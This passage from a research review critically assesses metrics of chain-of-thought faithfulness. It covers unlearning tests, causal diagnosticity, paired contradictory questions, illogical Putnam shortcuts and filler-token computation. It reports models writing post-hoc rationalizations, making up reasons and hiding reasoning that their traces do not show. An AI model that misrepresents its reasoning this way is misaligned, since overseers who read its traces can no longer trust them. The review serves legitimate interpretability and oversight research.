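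The other models show the same effect in a milder form. Across all 11 models, the pass rates for cutting the trace short and for paraphrasing it correlate at about −0.9 on this task. A model that seldom changes its answer will do badly on the first test and well on the second. Much of the disagreement between the two tests therefore reflects how easily a model's answer changes.

Parcalabescu and Frank present the disagreement between the tests as evidence that they do not measure faithfulness. The disagreement shows that the tests cannot all accurately measure the same quantity, but one of them may still measure faithfulness accurately. Agreement would not have proved much either, since tests can share a flaw.

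The tests also measure different things. The word insertion test applies to an explanation that the model writes after its answer, while the cue test applies to the trace before the answer, so Llama 2 7B's results of 65% and 1% are for different texts. Two tests of the same trace can also both be right if they measure different aspects of it. Zaman and Srivastava found that, among traces that failed the cue test, those of a small Llama model often passed a test that removes a step's content from the model's weights, while Gemma's did comparatively better on a test that replaces the trace with dots. Young, whose judges disagreed about which traces acknowledged a cue, concludes that researchers are measuring several related properties and calling them all faithfulness.

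CC-SHAP itself gave low scores. The averages for each model and task ranged from −0.37 to 0.35, all below the 0.46 in the worked example. The highest average was for GPT-2's traces on a task where its accuracy was 49% and guessing would give 50%. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral generally scored higher than the base versions, but there was no clear pattern for Falcon or by model size.

When Parcalabescu and Frank repeated one task three times, CC-SHAP hardly changed, while the other scores varied considerably because the models wrote new explanations each time. They also report that CC-SHAP agreed most often with the word-insertion test. However, they counted any correlation of 0.1 or more as agreement, and a correlation of 0.1 can easily arise by chance with 100 samples.

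### Removing a step from the weights

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, accept the criticism and try to meet it. If a researcher deletes "penguins are birds" from a trace, the model may still answer as before because its weights also contain that fact. They therefore call the match between a trace and the answer that follows it *contextual faithfulness*, and the match between a trace and what the model has stored in its weights *parametric faithfulness*. Their test for the latter works as follows:

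1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question twice, with and without a trace, and keep the question only if the two answers agree.
2. Split the trace into sentences.
3. For each sentence, take a copy of the original model and train it to make the sentence's content words less likely, while keeping its other outputs as close as possible to the original's.
4. Ask each altered copy the question without a trace.
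5. Count the trace as faithful if at least one copy gives a different answer.

The training could change the answer by damaging the model in general, so Tutek and colleagues included controls. The training lowered the probability of the target sentence by 19% to 72% on average, depending on the model and dataset. The altered copies kept 95% to 99.5% of their answers to 20 other questions from the same dataset, and their MMLU scores changed by at most 0.3 points.

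Across four small models and four datasets, 22% to 71% of traces counted as faithful under the unlearning test, compared with 16% to 65% under the test that adds a mistake to the trace. The unlearning figure was higher in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. When unlearning changed an answer, a new trace from the altered model usually supported a different answer too (67% to 94% of the time, according to a GPT-4o judge).

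Tutek and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound, since a model that can reach an answer in several ways may still give it after losing one of them. But unlearning can also change an answer by accident, which would inflate the figures. The risk grows with the length of the trace, because a trace passes if unlearning any one of its sentences changes the answer. If each round of unlearning changes 3% of unrelated answers, a trace with five sentences has about a 14% chance (1 − 0.97⁵) of passing by accident. Accidents at that rate could not explain most of the results, though they may be more common on the question that the sentence came from.

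A trace might also pass because it states the answer. In one of Tutek and colleagues' examples, unlearning the sentence that stated the answer made that answer less likely. One would expect this result whether or not the model had used the reasons in the other sentences. The test also cannot detect a cue that the trace doesn't mention, because it removes only what the trace contains.

Tutek and colleagues asked people to rate how well individual steps supported the answer. The ratings correlated at only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning those steps, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that readers judge plausibility.

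### Models with known reasons

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to supply the missing calibration by creating explanations whose faithfulness they knew in advance. In one example, they made two versions of a model, one with the false information that the capital of France is Berlin and the other that it is London. Both versions should answer "no" to the question "Is Paris the capital of France?" The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful for the Berlin version but unfaithful for the London version.

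A good metric should give the faithful explanation the higher score. Over a set Z of such pairs, the *diagnosticity* of a metric F is

D(F) = (1/|Z|) Σ 1[F(faithful) > F(unfaithful)]

so a metric that assigned scores at random would get about 0.5. The pairs covered fact checks, analogies, counting objects and questions that require several facts.

In the first version of the study, the metrics often did no better than random scores, and their performance depended heavily on the model. The metric that replaces the trace with dots had a diagnosticity of 0.82 on fact checks with Qwen2.5-7B but 0.28 with Gemma 2 9B, which means that with Gemma the unfaithful explanation usually scored at least as well as the faithful one. In the published version, Zaman and Srivastava found that this metric worked best overall, though results still varied across tasks and models.

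The word-insertion test scored 0.000 on every task in the first version, partly because the formula counts ties as errors. The test gives only a pass or a fail, so both explanations in a pair often get the same result. When Zaman and Srivastava scored the dots test on fact checks as pass or fail, its diagnosticity for Qwen fell from 0.82 to 0.008. It is therefore unfair to compare pass-or-fail tests with a baseline of 0.5, although the ties show that such tests cannot rank most pairs.

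The calibration also depends on whether the models held the false beliefs. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava put the new facts in the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves. They checked whether the supposedly faithful explanation was less surprising to each model than the other one. This was true of nearly all pairs in the fact-checking task but fewer than half in the analogy task, so the analogy labels and the scores based on them are doubtful. On analogies, CC-SHAP's diagnosticity for traces was 0.94 with Gemma and 0.32 with Qwen. Editing Qwen's weights instead of its prompt gave lower scores in a broadly similar pattern.

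Researchers already use this benchmark to choose metrics. *CASE* (2026), which presents a method for making traces more faithful, cites it as the reason for relying mainly on the dots test and on cutting the trace short. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) reports much less favourable results for cutting the trace short. It compares test results with labels for individual traces using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On logic questions, the kappa for cutting the trace short was −0.11 with Llama 3.1 8B and −0.15 with Qwen2.5-7B. None of the five tests that altered the trace or the answer options scored above 0.30 with any of the four models. The choice of benchmark can therefore determine which test looks reliable, and each benchmark's labels need their own justification.

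### Training on one metric

If several metrics reflect the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested this with a framework called FaithMATE. For each question, they sampled several traces from a model, scored them with one metric, and trained the model towards the trace with the best score. In some runs they also trained it away from the trace with the worst score. They then measured the trained model on all the metrics. The tests covered three models with 4 billion to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

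Training on one of the four tests that alter the trace raised the score on another of them in 45 of 72 cases on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. If the effects had been random, scores would have risen in about 36 cases for each type of question. Training on Tutek and colleagues' unlearning test improved the contextual metrics more reliably, in 24 of 30 cases on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic questions.

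In the clearest conflict, training on adding a mistake worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest this happens because a model passes the paraphrasing test by keeping its answer and the other tests by changing it. Parcalabescu and Frank's results show the same opposition. An ideal model would meet both demands by responding to changes in meaning and ignoring changes in wording. But training a model to react to altered traces could also make it react to rewording.

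Gains that carry over don't prove that the metrics measure faithfulness. In one example, a model was given the fact that rest is good for health and had to choose a good strategy for improving health. Before training, it chose a spa trip but wrote that the benefits of a spa were often aesthetic and might not improve general health. After training, it chose the spa trip again and cited the fact about rest. Sun and colleagues attribute most of the gains shared by the contextual metrics to changes of this kind, in which the trace comes to support the answer. These changes improve consistency, but the model could still have reached its answer in another way and used the new trace to justify it. Sun and colleagues state that no gold-standard metric exists and that they did not try to establish whether any of the metrics is valid.

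### Tracing the flow of information

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* proposes measures that track the route by which a prompt influences an answer. Write x for the prompt, t for the trace and a for the answer. The ideal is for information to pass from x to t and from t to a, with no shortcut from x to a. This gives three requirements:

- *Sufficiency*: the trace leaves little doubt about the answer, so the entropy H(a | t) is low.
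- *Completeness*: once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost nothing, so the mutual information I(x; a | t) is close to zero.
- *Necessity*: changing the trace would change the answer.

One way to measure completeness is to block the answer tokens from attending to the prompt, and then calculate how far the answer probabilities move:

D = Σₐ p(a | x, t) × ln[p(a | x, t) / p(a | t)]

Suppose a question has two options, and the model gives option B a probability of 0.9 normally and 0.3 with the prompt blocked. Then D = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79. D would be 0 if blocking the prompt did not change these probabilities. Another measure uses gradients, which show how sensitive the answer is to a small change in each token's internal representation. The prompt's share of the total sensitivity indicates how much the model relies on the shortcut.

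Even when the answer tokens are blocked from attending to the prompt, a cue in the prompt could reach the answer through the trace's internal states without appearing in the words of the trace. The model computes those states while attending to the prompt, and the answer tokens can attend to them.

To validate the measures, the researchers used questions on which a cue had changed the answer, and had four frontier models judge whether each trace acknowledged the cue's influence. They judged that Qwen3-8B's traces did so in 89.4% of cases and those of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient measures also ranked Qwen as more faithful, but the attention-blocking measure of necessity ranked the two models in the opposite order. A separate analysis found that the corresponding measure of completeness was unreliable when the model was nearly certain of its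 answer.

This is weak evidence for the measures that did well. With only two models to rank, a measure with no connection to faithfulness would get the order right half the time. In addition, the standard of comparison was the cue test, which relies on outputs. If that test measures only consistency, agreeing with it cannot show that an internal measure captures anything more.

### What access to internals changes

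The metric in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) has a similar problem. It uses activation patching, in which researchers copy internal activations from one run of a model into another to see which of them affect the output. The metric scores how consistently the same activations affect the answer and the explanation. This method examines the model's internals instead of only comparing outputs, but it still measures consistency between two things the model produced. As with CC-SHAP, an explanation could depend on the right parts of the model and describe their role wrongly.

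Parcalabescu and Frank wrote that even if researchers could examine the parameters behind an answer and its explanation, it would be unclear how much the two sets could differ before the explanation stopped being faithful. With access to a model's internals, researchers no longer have to infer everything about a process from outputs, but they have to decide which internal quantity represents the model's reasons and how closely a sentence in ordinary language must match it. Researchers can't determine that threshold by measuring activations, so Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use applies here too.

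Internal measures can still settle narrower questions, including some that are hard to answer from outputs. Unlearning can show that an answer depends on a stored fact, even if the model could have restored that fact after a researcher deleted it from the trace. Gradients can show that an answer is unusually sensitive to one sentence of a prompt, even if nobody had thought to test that sentence. In the train example, this could lead a researcher to the user's opinion, but the researcher would still have to remove the opinion and ask again to find out whether it had changed the answer.

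## Contradictory answers as evidence of unfaithful reasoning

Researchers can also look for hidden influences on a model's answers without adding a cue to the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of ordinary factual questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". They sampled each question several times and treated contradictions that persisted across samples as a sign that the reasoning traces were unfaithful. The experiment therefore involves all three senses of self-consistency. The paper first appeared in 2025, and ICML, a machine learning conference, published it in 2026.

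Arcuschin and colleagues looked for what they call "implicit post-hoc rationalization". In their account, something about the form of a question inclines the model towards "yes" or "no", and the model then writes a trace that justifies that answer without mentioning the inclination.

### The paired questions

Each question compares two things on one of 29 properties, such as the length of books, the release dates of films or the latitude of lakes. Arcuschin and colleagues chose fairly obscure items and kept only those whose values they could find in at least two web sources. They then used a language model to remove ambiguous questions and pairs where "yes" to both or "no" to both could be correct. This left 4,834 pairs, each with one question whose correct answer is "yes" and one whose correct answer is "no".

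Fifteen models and one pretrained baseline answered every question ten times at temperature 0.7, writing a trace before each answer. A pair counts as unfaithful if it meets three criteria:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differs by at least 50 percentage points. If every response is a "yes" or a "no", this means that at least 15 of the 20 responses give the same answer.
2. Over all questions with the same property and comparison (for example, which of two books is shorter), the share of "yes" answers is at least five points away from the correct 50%.
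3. The question with the lower accuracy is the one whose correct answer goes against that lean.

One flagged pair asks about the Ajay River in India, at about 23° north, and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina at about 24° south. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 samples when asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, but wrongly answered "no" in 126 of 200 when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. If the other 74 answers were all "yes", its accuracy was 99% on the first question and 37% on the second, a gap of 62 percentage points. It did worse on the question whose correct answer was "yes", so the pair meets the other two criteria if the model generally leaned towards "no" on such questions.

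A majority vote would return "no" to both questions, with vote agreement of 0.99 and 0.63. Taking more samples makes this contradiction more likely, and a vote over 101 samples would be wrong about the salt flat more than 99% of the time. Voting also gives contradictory answers to almost every other flagged pair. If 15 of 20 responses agree, the same answer wins both votes, unless it gets all ten responses to one question and five of the ten to the other, which is a tie.

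The evidence that Gemini leans towards "no" comes from its traces, since the counts alone could arise without a lean. Gemini used two arguments in its traces. One compares latitudes, and the other holds that "south of" means little for places on different continents, so the answer is "no". A model that picked the continents argument 63% of the time, whatever the question, would always answer "no" about the river, because both arguments lead to "no" there. It would answer "no" about the salt flat 63% of the time. Gemini's answers match these rates almost exactly. However, Gemini consistently compared latitudes when asked about the river and brought up the continents when asked about the salt flat, where only that argument leads to "no".

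### Rates and robustness

The share of pairs that met all three criteria was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 (18 pairs) and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 1,024 tokens of thinking (2 pairs). The rate reflects more than accuracy, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about equally accurate but had rates of 1.84% and 0.45%.

Claude's rate of unfaithful pairs was as low as 0.04% partly because the model sometimes declined to answer. With 1,024 tokens of thinking, at least one of the ten responses was "unknown" on 27.1% of questions. With up to 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5%, and the rate of unfaithful pairs rose to 0.25%. Arcuschin and colleagues read some of the longer traces and found that the model had made up reasons for answers it had previously declined to give.

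With ten samples per question, chance can also produce flagged pairs. Suppose a model answers a group of questions at random, saying "yes" 55% of the time. It will give 15 or more "yes" answers out of 20 on about 5.5% of pairs, and those pairs will meet all three criteria. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore drew 100 samples per question for the flagged pairs of the eight models with the lowest rates. Averaged across the eight models, 76% of the pairs still met the criteria. This average gives each model equal weight, including two that scored 100% but had only nine flagged pairs between them. Counting every pair equally gives about 70%. Some of the pairs that no longer met the criteria may still be contradictory, with a gap of slightly less than 50 points.

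GPT-4o-mini was not among those eight models, but other checks suggest that its contradictions are stable. Its rate stayed between 12.7% and 13.7% at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, and the contradictions came from the same groups of questions each time. The rate was still 12.81% when the prompt allowed "N/A" as an answer. In a separate set of 2,650 geographical pairs, places compared by latitude had nearly the same longitude and vice versa, which greatly weakens objections like the one about continents. GPT-4o-mini's rate there was 9.06%, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no flagged pairs.

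Arcuschin and colleagues also varied the thresholds. They report that the ranking of models never changed, but their figures show some reversals. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a higher rate than Gemini 1.5 Pro when the threshold for the accuracy gap is 40 points (10.1% against 7.6%) and a slightly lower one when it is 60 (5.4% against 5.6%). The broad division between models with high and low rates holds.

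Ambiguous questions are a more serious problem for the lowest rates. Two people checked samples of the final pairs by hand and judged 2.0% and 1.5% of them ambiguous. At 2%, the full set would contain about 97 ambiguous pairs, several times the number flagged for DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude with thinking. One pair flagged for Claude with 64,000 tokens is about whether the city of Mérida in Venezuela is smaller than Pavlohrad in Ukraine, but Spanish Wikipedia gives Mérida's area as 26.98 km² and English Wikipedia gives it as 59.39 km². Before Arcuschin and colleagues improved their ambiguity filter, the rates ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%. The results are good evidence of stable contradictions in GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the few pairs flagged for the best models could mostly be ambiguous questions that the filter missed.

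### Did the wording change what the model recalled?

Even a stable contradiction is not enough to show that a trace misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues discuss a rival explanation, in which the wording of a question affects which facts the model recalls, and those facts determine the answer.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, answered "yes" both when asked whether the novel *The Great Hunt* is longer than *House of Leaves* and when asked the reverse. It put *House of Leaves* at about 700 pages each time. It gave *The Great Hunt* over 800 pages in seven of ten responses to the first question and about 600 in all ten responses to the second. The model may have been biased towards "yes" and produced a page count to fit. Or asking whether a book is longer may just make the model more likely to give a high page count for that book. If so, the model did get its answer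 by comparing 800 with 700, and the trace is accurate about that step, though it does not show where the 800 came from.

Arcuschin and colleagues give three reasons to prefer rationalization. One is that the errors are systematic, since a model's lean towards "yes" or "no" depends on the property and the comparison. But this evidence is not fully independent of the flagged pairs, because contradictory answers contribute to the lean. In a group of 100 pairs, a model that says "yes" to both questions in ten pairs and gets everything else right has a "yes" share of 55%. The third criterion also discards any contradiction that goes against the lean. A recall effect could be systematic too, if the word "longer" regularly led the model to recall high page counts.

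Their next reason is based on the content of the traces. A language model sorted the flagged pairs by how the two sets of traces differed, and could place a pair in several categories.

| Model | Pairs flagged | Facts changed | Argument switched | Answer flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 51.2% | 78.3% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 67.2% | 44.6% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 76.2% | 28.1% | 45.6% |
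| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 35.8% | 76.4% | 58.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | 14.3% | 7.9% | 93.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% | 100% | 15.4% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1,024 thinking tokens | 0.04% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Among the eight models with at least 30 flagged pairs, the median model switched arguments without changing the facts in 18% of pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues argue that differences in recall cannot explain these cases. The 18% is uncertain, however, because human readers agreed with only about a third of the classifier's argument-switching labels. For the three models with the lowest rates in the table, every flagged pair involved changed facts, so the recall explanation is hardest to rule out for them.

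Flipped answers are better evidence against recall as the explanation. The model's reasoning stays the same for both questions, but it fails to reverse the final "yes" or "no", so the answer conflicts with the trace even though the recalled facts don't differ. The classifier was only moderately reliable here too, though when Arcuschin and colleagues reviewed its disagreements with the human labels, they found several real flips that people had missed.

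The model lacked reliable knowledge of some of the facts it changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking answered that the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran* in all 25 responses to one version of the question, and that *Puratchikkaaran* came out later in 23 of 25 responses to the other. It always correctly dated *Taal* to 1999 but changed the date of *Puratchikkaaran*. When asked directly for that date five times, it gave 1987 twice and dates between 2008 and 2013 three times. It expressed uncertainty about the dates in 32% of its traces but in none of its final responses. The model was therefore not recalling the date of *Puratchikkaaran*, but the example does not show whether a lean towards "yes" produced the dates or the question's wording did so directly.

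The third reason comes from the internal activations of one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Arcuschin and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict a quantity from these activations. Using activations from a point in the prompt, before any trace existed, the best probe predicted how often the model would say "yes" to each group of questions. It accounted for about 67% of the variation between groups on properties left out of its training. This figure somewhat overstates the probes' accuracy because it is the best result from many layers and positions. More importantly, both explanations start with the wording of the prompt, so both allow a probe to predict the lean before the trace begins.

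Arcuschin and colleagues suggest altering those activations to see whether the answers change. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports experiments that decode and steer answers a model has already committed to. According to Arcuschin and colleagues, an earlier report by Cox found that models induced to change their answers made up facts to support the new ones. This finding shows that models can rationalize as the hypothesis requires, but not that they did so on the paired questions.

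The order of the names also appears to matter when the answer is not "yes" or "no". Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open models questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" and separately asked for the lengths. The models often chose the river that was shorter by their own figures, and the order of the names was the strongest of the three shortcuts tested. Writing a trace made all the models rely more on the figures. If order still affects the answer once a model writes out its figures, it may do so by changing those figures. One could test this by rewording the film and book questions as "which" questions and checking whether the dates and page counts still change with the order of the names.

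### Behavioural and "cognitive" faithfulness

Arcuschin and colleagues partly accept Parcalabescu and Frank's criticism of output-based tests. They say they measure *behavioural faithfulness*, meaning that a model's traces and answers are consistent across controlled pairs of prompts. A pair fails if no single, stable rule of reasoning fits the model's behaviour on both questions, even if each trace makes sense on its own. They describe behavioural faithfulness as necessary but not sufficient for "cognitive" faithfulness, which concerns the model's internal computations.

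Consistency may not be necessary for faithfulness either, since two faithful traces can conflict. Gemini's traces would be an example if the model actually compared latitudes on one occasion and dismissed such comparisons on another. The case for unfaithfulness rests on the direction of the contradictions. An erratic model should answer "yes" to both questions about as often as "no" to both, so a steady preference for one of these suggests an influence if the traces never mention it. As in a cue test, the traces may still be accurate about the steps they do contain.

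The test also misses any rationalization that ends in the right answer, because correct answers to both questions never conflict. It could miss many cases this way. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* mostly describes models that had settled on a correct answer in advance, and leaves reasoning models to future work. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that the traces of nine open-weight models often continued after the model had committed to an answer internally. A model could do this on every question and have no flagged pairs.

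### Yes-no bias in newer models

The models in the paired-question experiment date from 2025 or earlier. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran a related test on ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Huang asked each model whether it approved of a course of action in a moral dilemma and, separately, whether it opposed it. A model may answer "no" to both because it favours the word "no", favours the option in a certain position, or tends to reject what the question proposes. A pair of opposite questions cannot separate these causes, so Huang also varied the order of the options and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

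On a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking scored −0.91 on the ordinary paired questions, so it said "no" to almost everything. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this and its position for −0.21. With neutral labels, the model showed almost no tendency to reject what the question proposed. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked nearly unbiased on the ordinary pairs (−0.08) but strongly preferred the affirmative verdict with neutral labels (+0.42). A score near 0 on paired yes-or-no questions can therefore mask a preference for one verdict that the format cancels out.

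Asking for reasoning changed these biases but did not generally remove them, although all of them were small in Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports strong preferences for "yes" in some current models and for "no" in others. These results do not replicate the work of Arcuschin and colleagues, because moral dilemmas have no answer key and Huang measured decisions without checking the reasons in traces. They do show that the kind of bias Arcuschin and colleagues proposed as a cause still exists.

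### Illogical shortcuts in mathematics

Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for unfaithfulness within single traces, using 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. They searched solutions with correct final answers for steps that were clearly illogical, helped the model reach its answer, and went unacknowledged. A language model picked out candidates, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

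One problem is to find the positive integers n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking turned off, tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards, although the trace contains no such examination, and gave the correct answer, n = 1.

Such shortcuts appeared in 18.8% of Claude's correct solutions without thinking and 4.4% with thinking. The rates were 3.7% for DeepSeek V3 and 1.2% for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. This evidence doesn't require a second question, because it is a gap between the work a trace describes and the work it contains. But an illogical step can also be a faithful record of bad reasoning. If Claude did generalise from one case, only the remark about careful examination is false.

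To find out whether the models could recognise these errors, Arcuschin and colleagues had them grade their own solutions in a new conversation. Claude without thinking marked a step as illogical in all 13 of its solutions with confirmed shortcuts, but also in 40 of its other 56 correct solutions. The researchers take the first result as a sign that it was aware of the errors, but the second makes this much weaker evidence of awareness.

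## Does the trace change the answer?

Researchers can also edit a trace and see whether the model's answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues, nearly all at Anthropic, introduced four such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They ran the tests on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Parcalabescu and Frank later included these tests in their comparison.

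| Test | Change to the trace | Result that counts against the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | The researchers cut it off after some of its sentences | The answer stays the same |
| Added mistake | A second model puts an error in one sentence, and the first model continues from there | The answer stays the same |
| Paraphrase | A second model rewords the beginning without seeing the question, and the first model continues | Accuracy falls |
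| Filler tokens | Dots replace the whole trace | Accuracy rises above its level with no trace |

An unchanged answer counts against the trace in the first two tests because it suggests that the model did not need the missing or damaged steps. In the paraphrase test, it counts in the trace's favour, because if rewording lowered accuracy, the model might have been using its choice of words to store information that a reader could not see. The filler test checks whether a trace helps only by giving the model more tokens to compute over.

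In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, which makes 7.2% of the population. The second model added a mistake to the written steps by changing 24% to 20%. The first model continued from there to 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%, so its answer depended on the written steps.

### Results from 2023

The full trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. A trace could also change answers without making them much more accurate. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, traces raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, but cutting them short changed the answer more often than on any other task except AQuA.

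Paraphrasing the trace hardly affected accuracy, and filler tokens did not raise it. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did not benefit from filler tokens either, but warns that larger models might.

Some models now answer more accurately when given filler. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points for open models on two of the benchmarks that Lanham and colleagues used. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put filler dots between the question and the answer for DeepSeek V3. Accuracy rose from 54% to 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and from 31% to 61% on systems of equations. When they copied the model's internal states at the dots from one system of equations to another, the answer changed 35% of the time, so the model was using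 information in those states.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on nested arithmetic from 45.8% to 57.0% but did not help several other models. Extra computation may not explain every gain, because in one experiment with a Qwen model the gain persisted even when the filler positions had no access to the question. Still, the 2023 result no longer rules out that a model does useful work alongside a trace without writing it down.

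### Comparing answers with and without a trace

To study model size, Lanham and colleagues used a measure that needs less compute, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with a full trace as with none. They treated a high share as a sign of less faithful reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, the answers with and without a trace matched more often for larger models and easier sums.

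A simpler explanation for the addition result is that a model that can already do a sum doesn't need to write out the steps. Lanham and colleagues noted that reasoning a model writes after settling on an answer can still be faithful, and that reasoning that affects the answer can be unfaithful.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the measurement on three families of open models. Some weak models gave matching answers because they favoured one letter regardless of the options. To correct for this, they divided U, the share of matching answers, by N, the share of questions on which the model kept the same letter after they shuffled the options. The corrected score, U/N, had a strong positive correlation with accuracy (R² = 0.74, compared with 0.025 for U alone).

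The correction probably produces part of that relationship. A model that always chooses "A" gives the same letter after every shuffle, so N = 1. A model that always answers four-option questions correctly gives the same letter only a quarter of the time, so N = 0.25. If U is 0.8 for both, dividing U by N gives 0.8 for the first model and 3.2 for the second. Bentham and colleagues rightly warn against treating the rate of changed answers as a measure of faithfulness, but the easy sum supports their warning better than the correlation does.

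### Does voting make traces more faithful?

Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, used the same comparison to study majority voting. Four models answered 100 GSM8K problems with 1, 5 and 20 sampled traces per problem, at temperature 0.7. Each model also gave a direct answer, with no explanation, at temperature 0. A trace scores 1 ("faithful") if its answer differs from the direct answer and 0 if they match.

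| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 samples | Average score with 1, 5 and 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 0.540, 0.510, 0.499 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 0.270, 0.891, 0.661 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 0.440, 0.476, 0.541 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 81%, 86%, 83% | 0.260, 0.212, 0.217 |

Mehta concludes that the effect of voting depends on the model, and that Claude "overthinks" when it has to produce several traces, second-guessing answers that were right at first. The drop in Claude's accuracy was well within chance (p = 0.58), but the rise in its score was not.

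The score is a poor measure of faithfulness because it makes a model look unfaithful when it solves an easy problem both with and without a trace, and faithful when its reasoning introduces an error. One of Mehta's examples asks how much someone earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. The answer is $10, and five sampled traces gave 10, 12, 12, 12 and 10. If the direct answer was 10, the two correct traces score 0 and the three mistaken ones score 1.

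For DeepSeek, the score roughly measures how often the model is wrong without a trace. Its traces were right 98% of the time and disagreed with its direct answers 44% of the time, so between 42% and 46% of the direct answers must have been wrong, which is close to the score of 0.440. The other models seem to follow the same pattern. In tests by Baherwani and colleagues, accuracy on nested arithmetic without a trace or filler was 51.0% for Gemini 3 Flash, 45.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, 34.5% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 23.2% for GPT-5.2. Mehta's one-sample scores rank the four models in exactly the reverse order, although Gemini and Claude are nearly tied.

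### Why the number of samples should not matter

Write qᵢ for the chance that a trace for problem i ends in a different answer from the direct one. Mehta describes scoring every trace separately and averaging, so the expected score for that problem with N traces is

(1/N) × (qᵢ + qᵢ + ... + qᵢ) = qᵢ

for any N. More samples make the estimate steadier but do not move it up or down. Nor can the model overthink because of the other samples, since each trace is a separate response to the same prompt.

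With one trace for each of 100 problems, the average has a standard error of 0.04 to 0.05. That is enough to account for the small changes in GPT-5.2 and Gemini. DeepSeek's rise of 0.10 is about two standard errors, which is not unusual among eight comparisons. Claude's rise of 0.62 is too large for sampling error to explain.

Combining the scores differently would not produce this result. If Mehta had compared only the winning answer with the direct one, a vote over five samples could have raised the average score from 0.27 to about 0.32 at most. If a problem had instead counted as faithful when any of its traces disagreed with the direct answer, the score should have kept rising with 20 samples, but it fell to 0.661.

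Some data seem to be missing, but that isn't enough to explain the score either. An accuracy of 74.3% is impossible with 100 problems that are each right or wrong. The largest number of problems, up to 100, that gives this figure is 74, with 55 right. If 27 traces out of 100 disagreed with the direct answer, and all 26 missing problems were ones where the two agreed, the score would rise only to 27/74, or 0.36.

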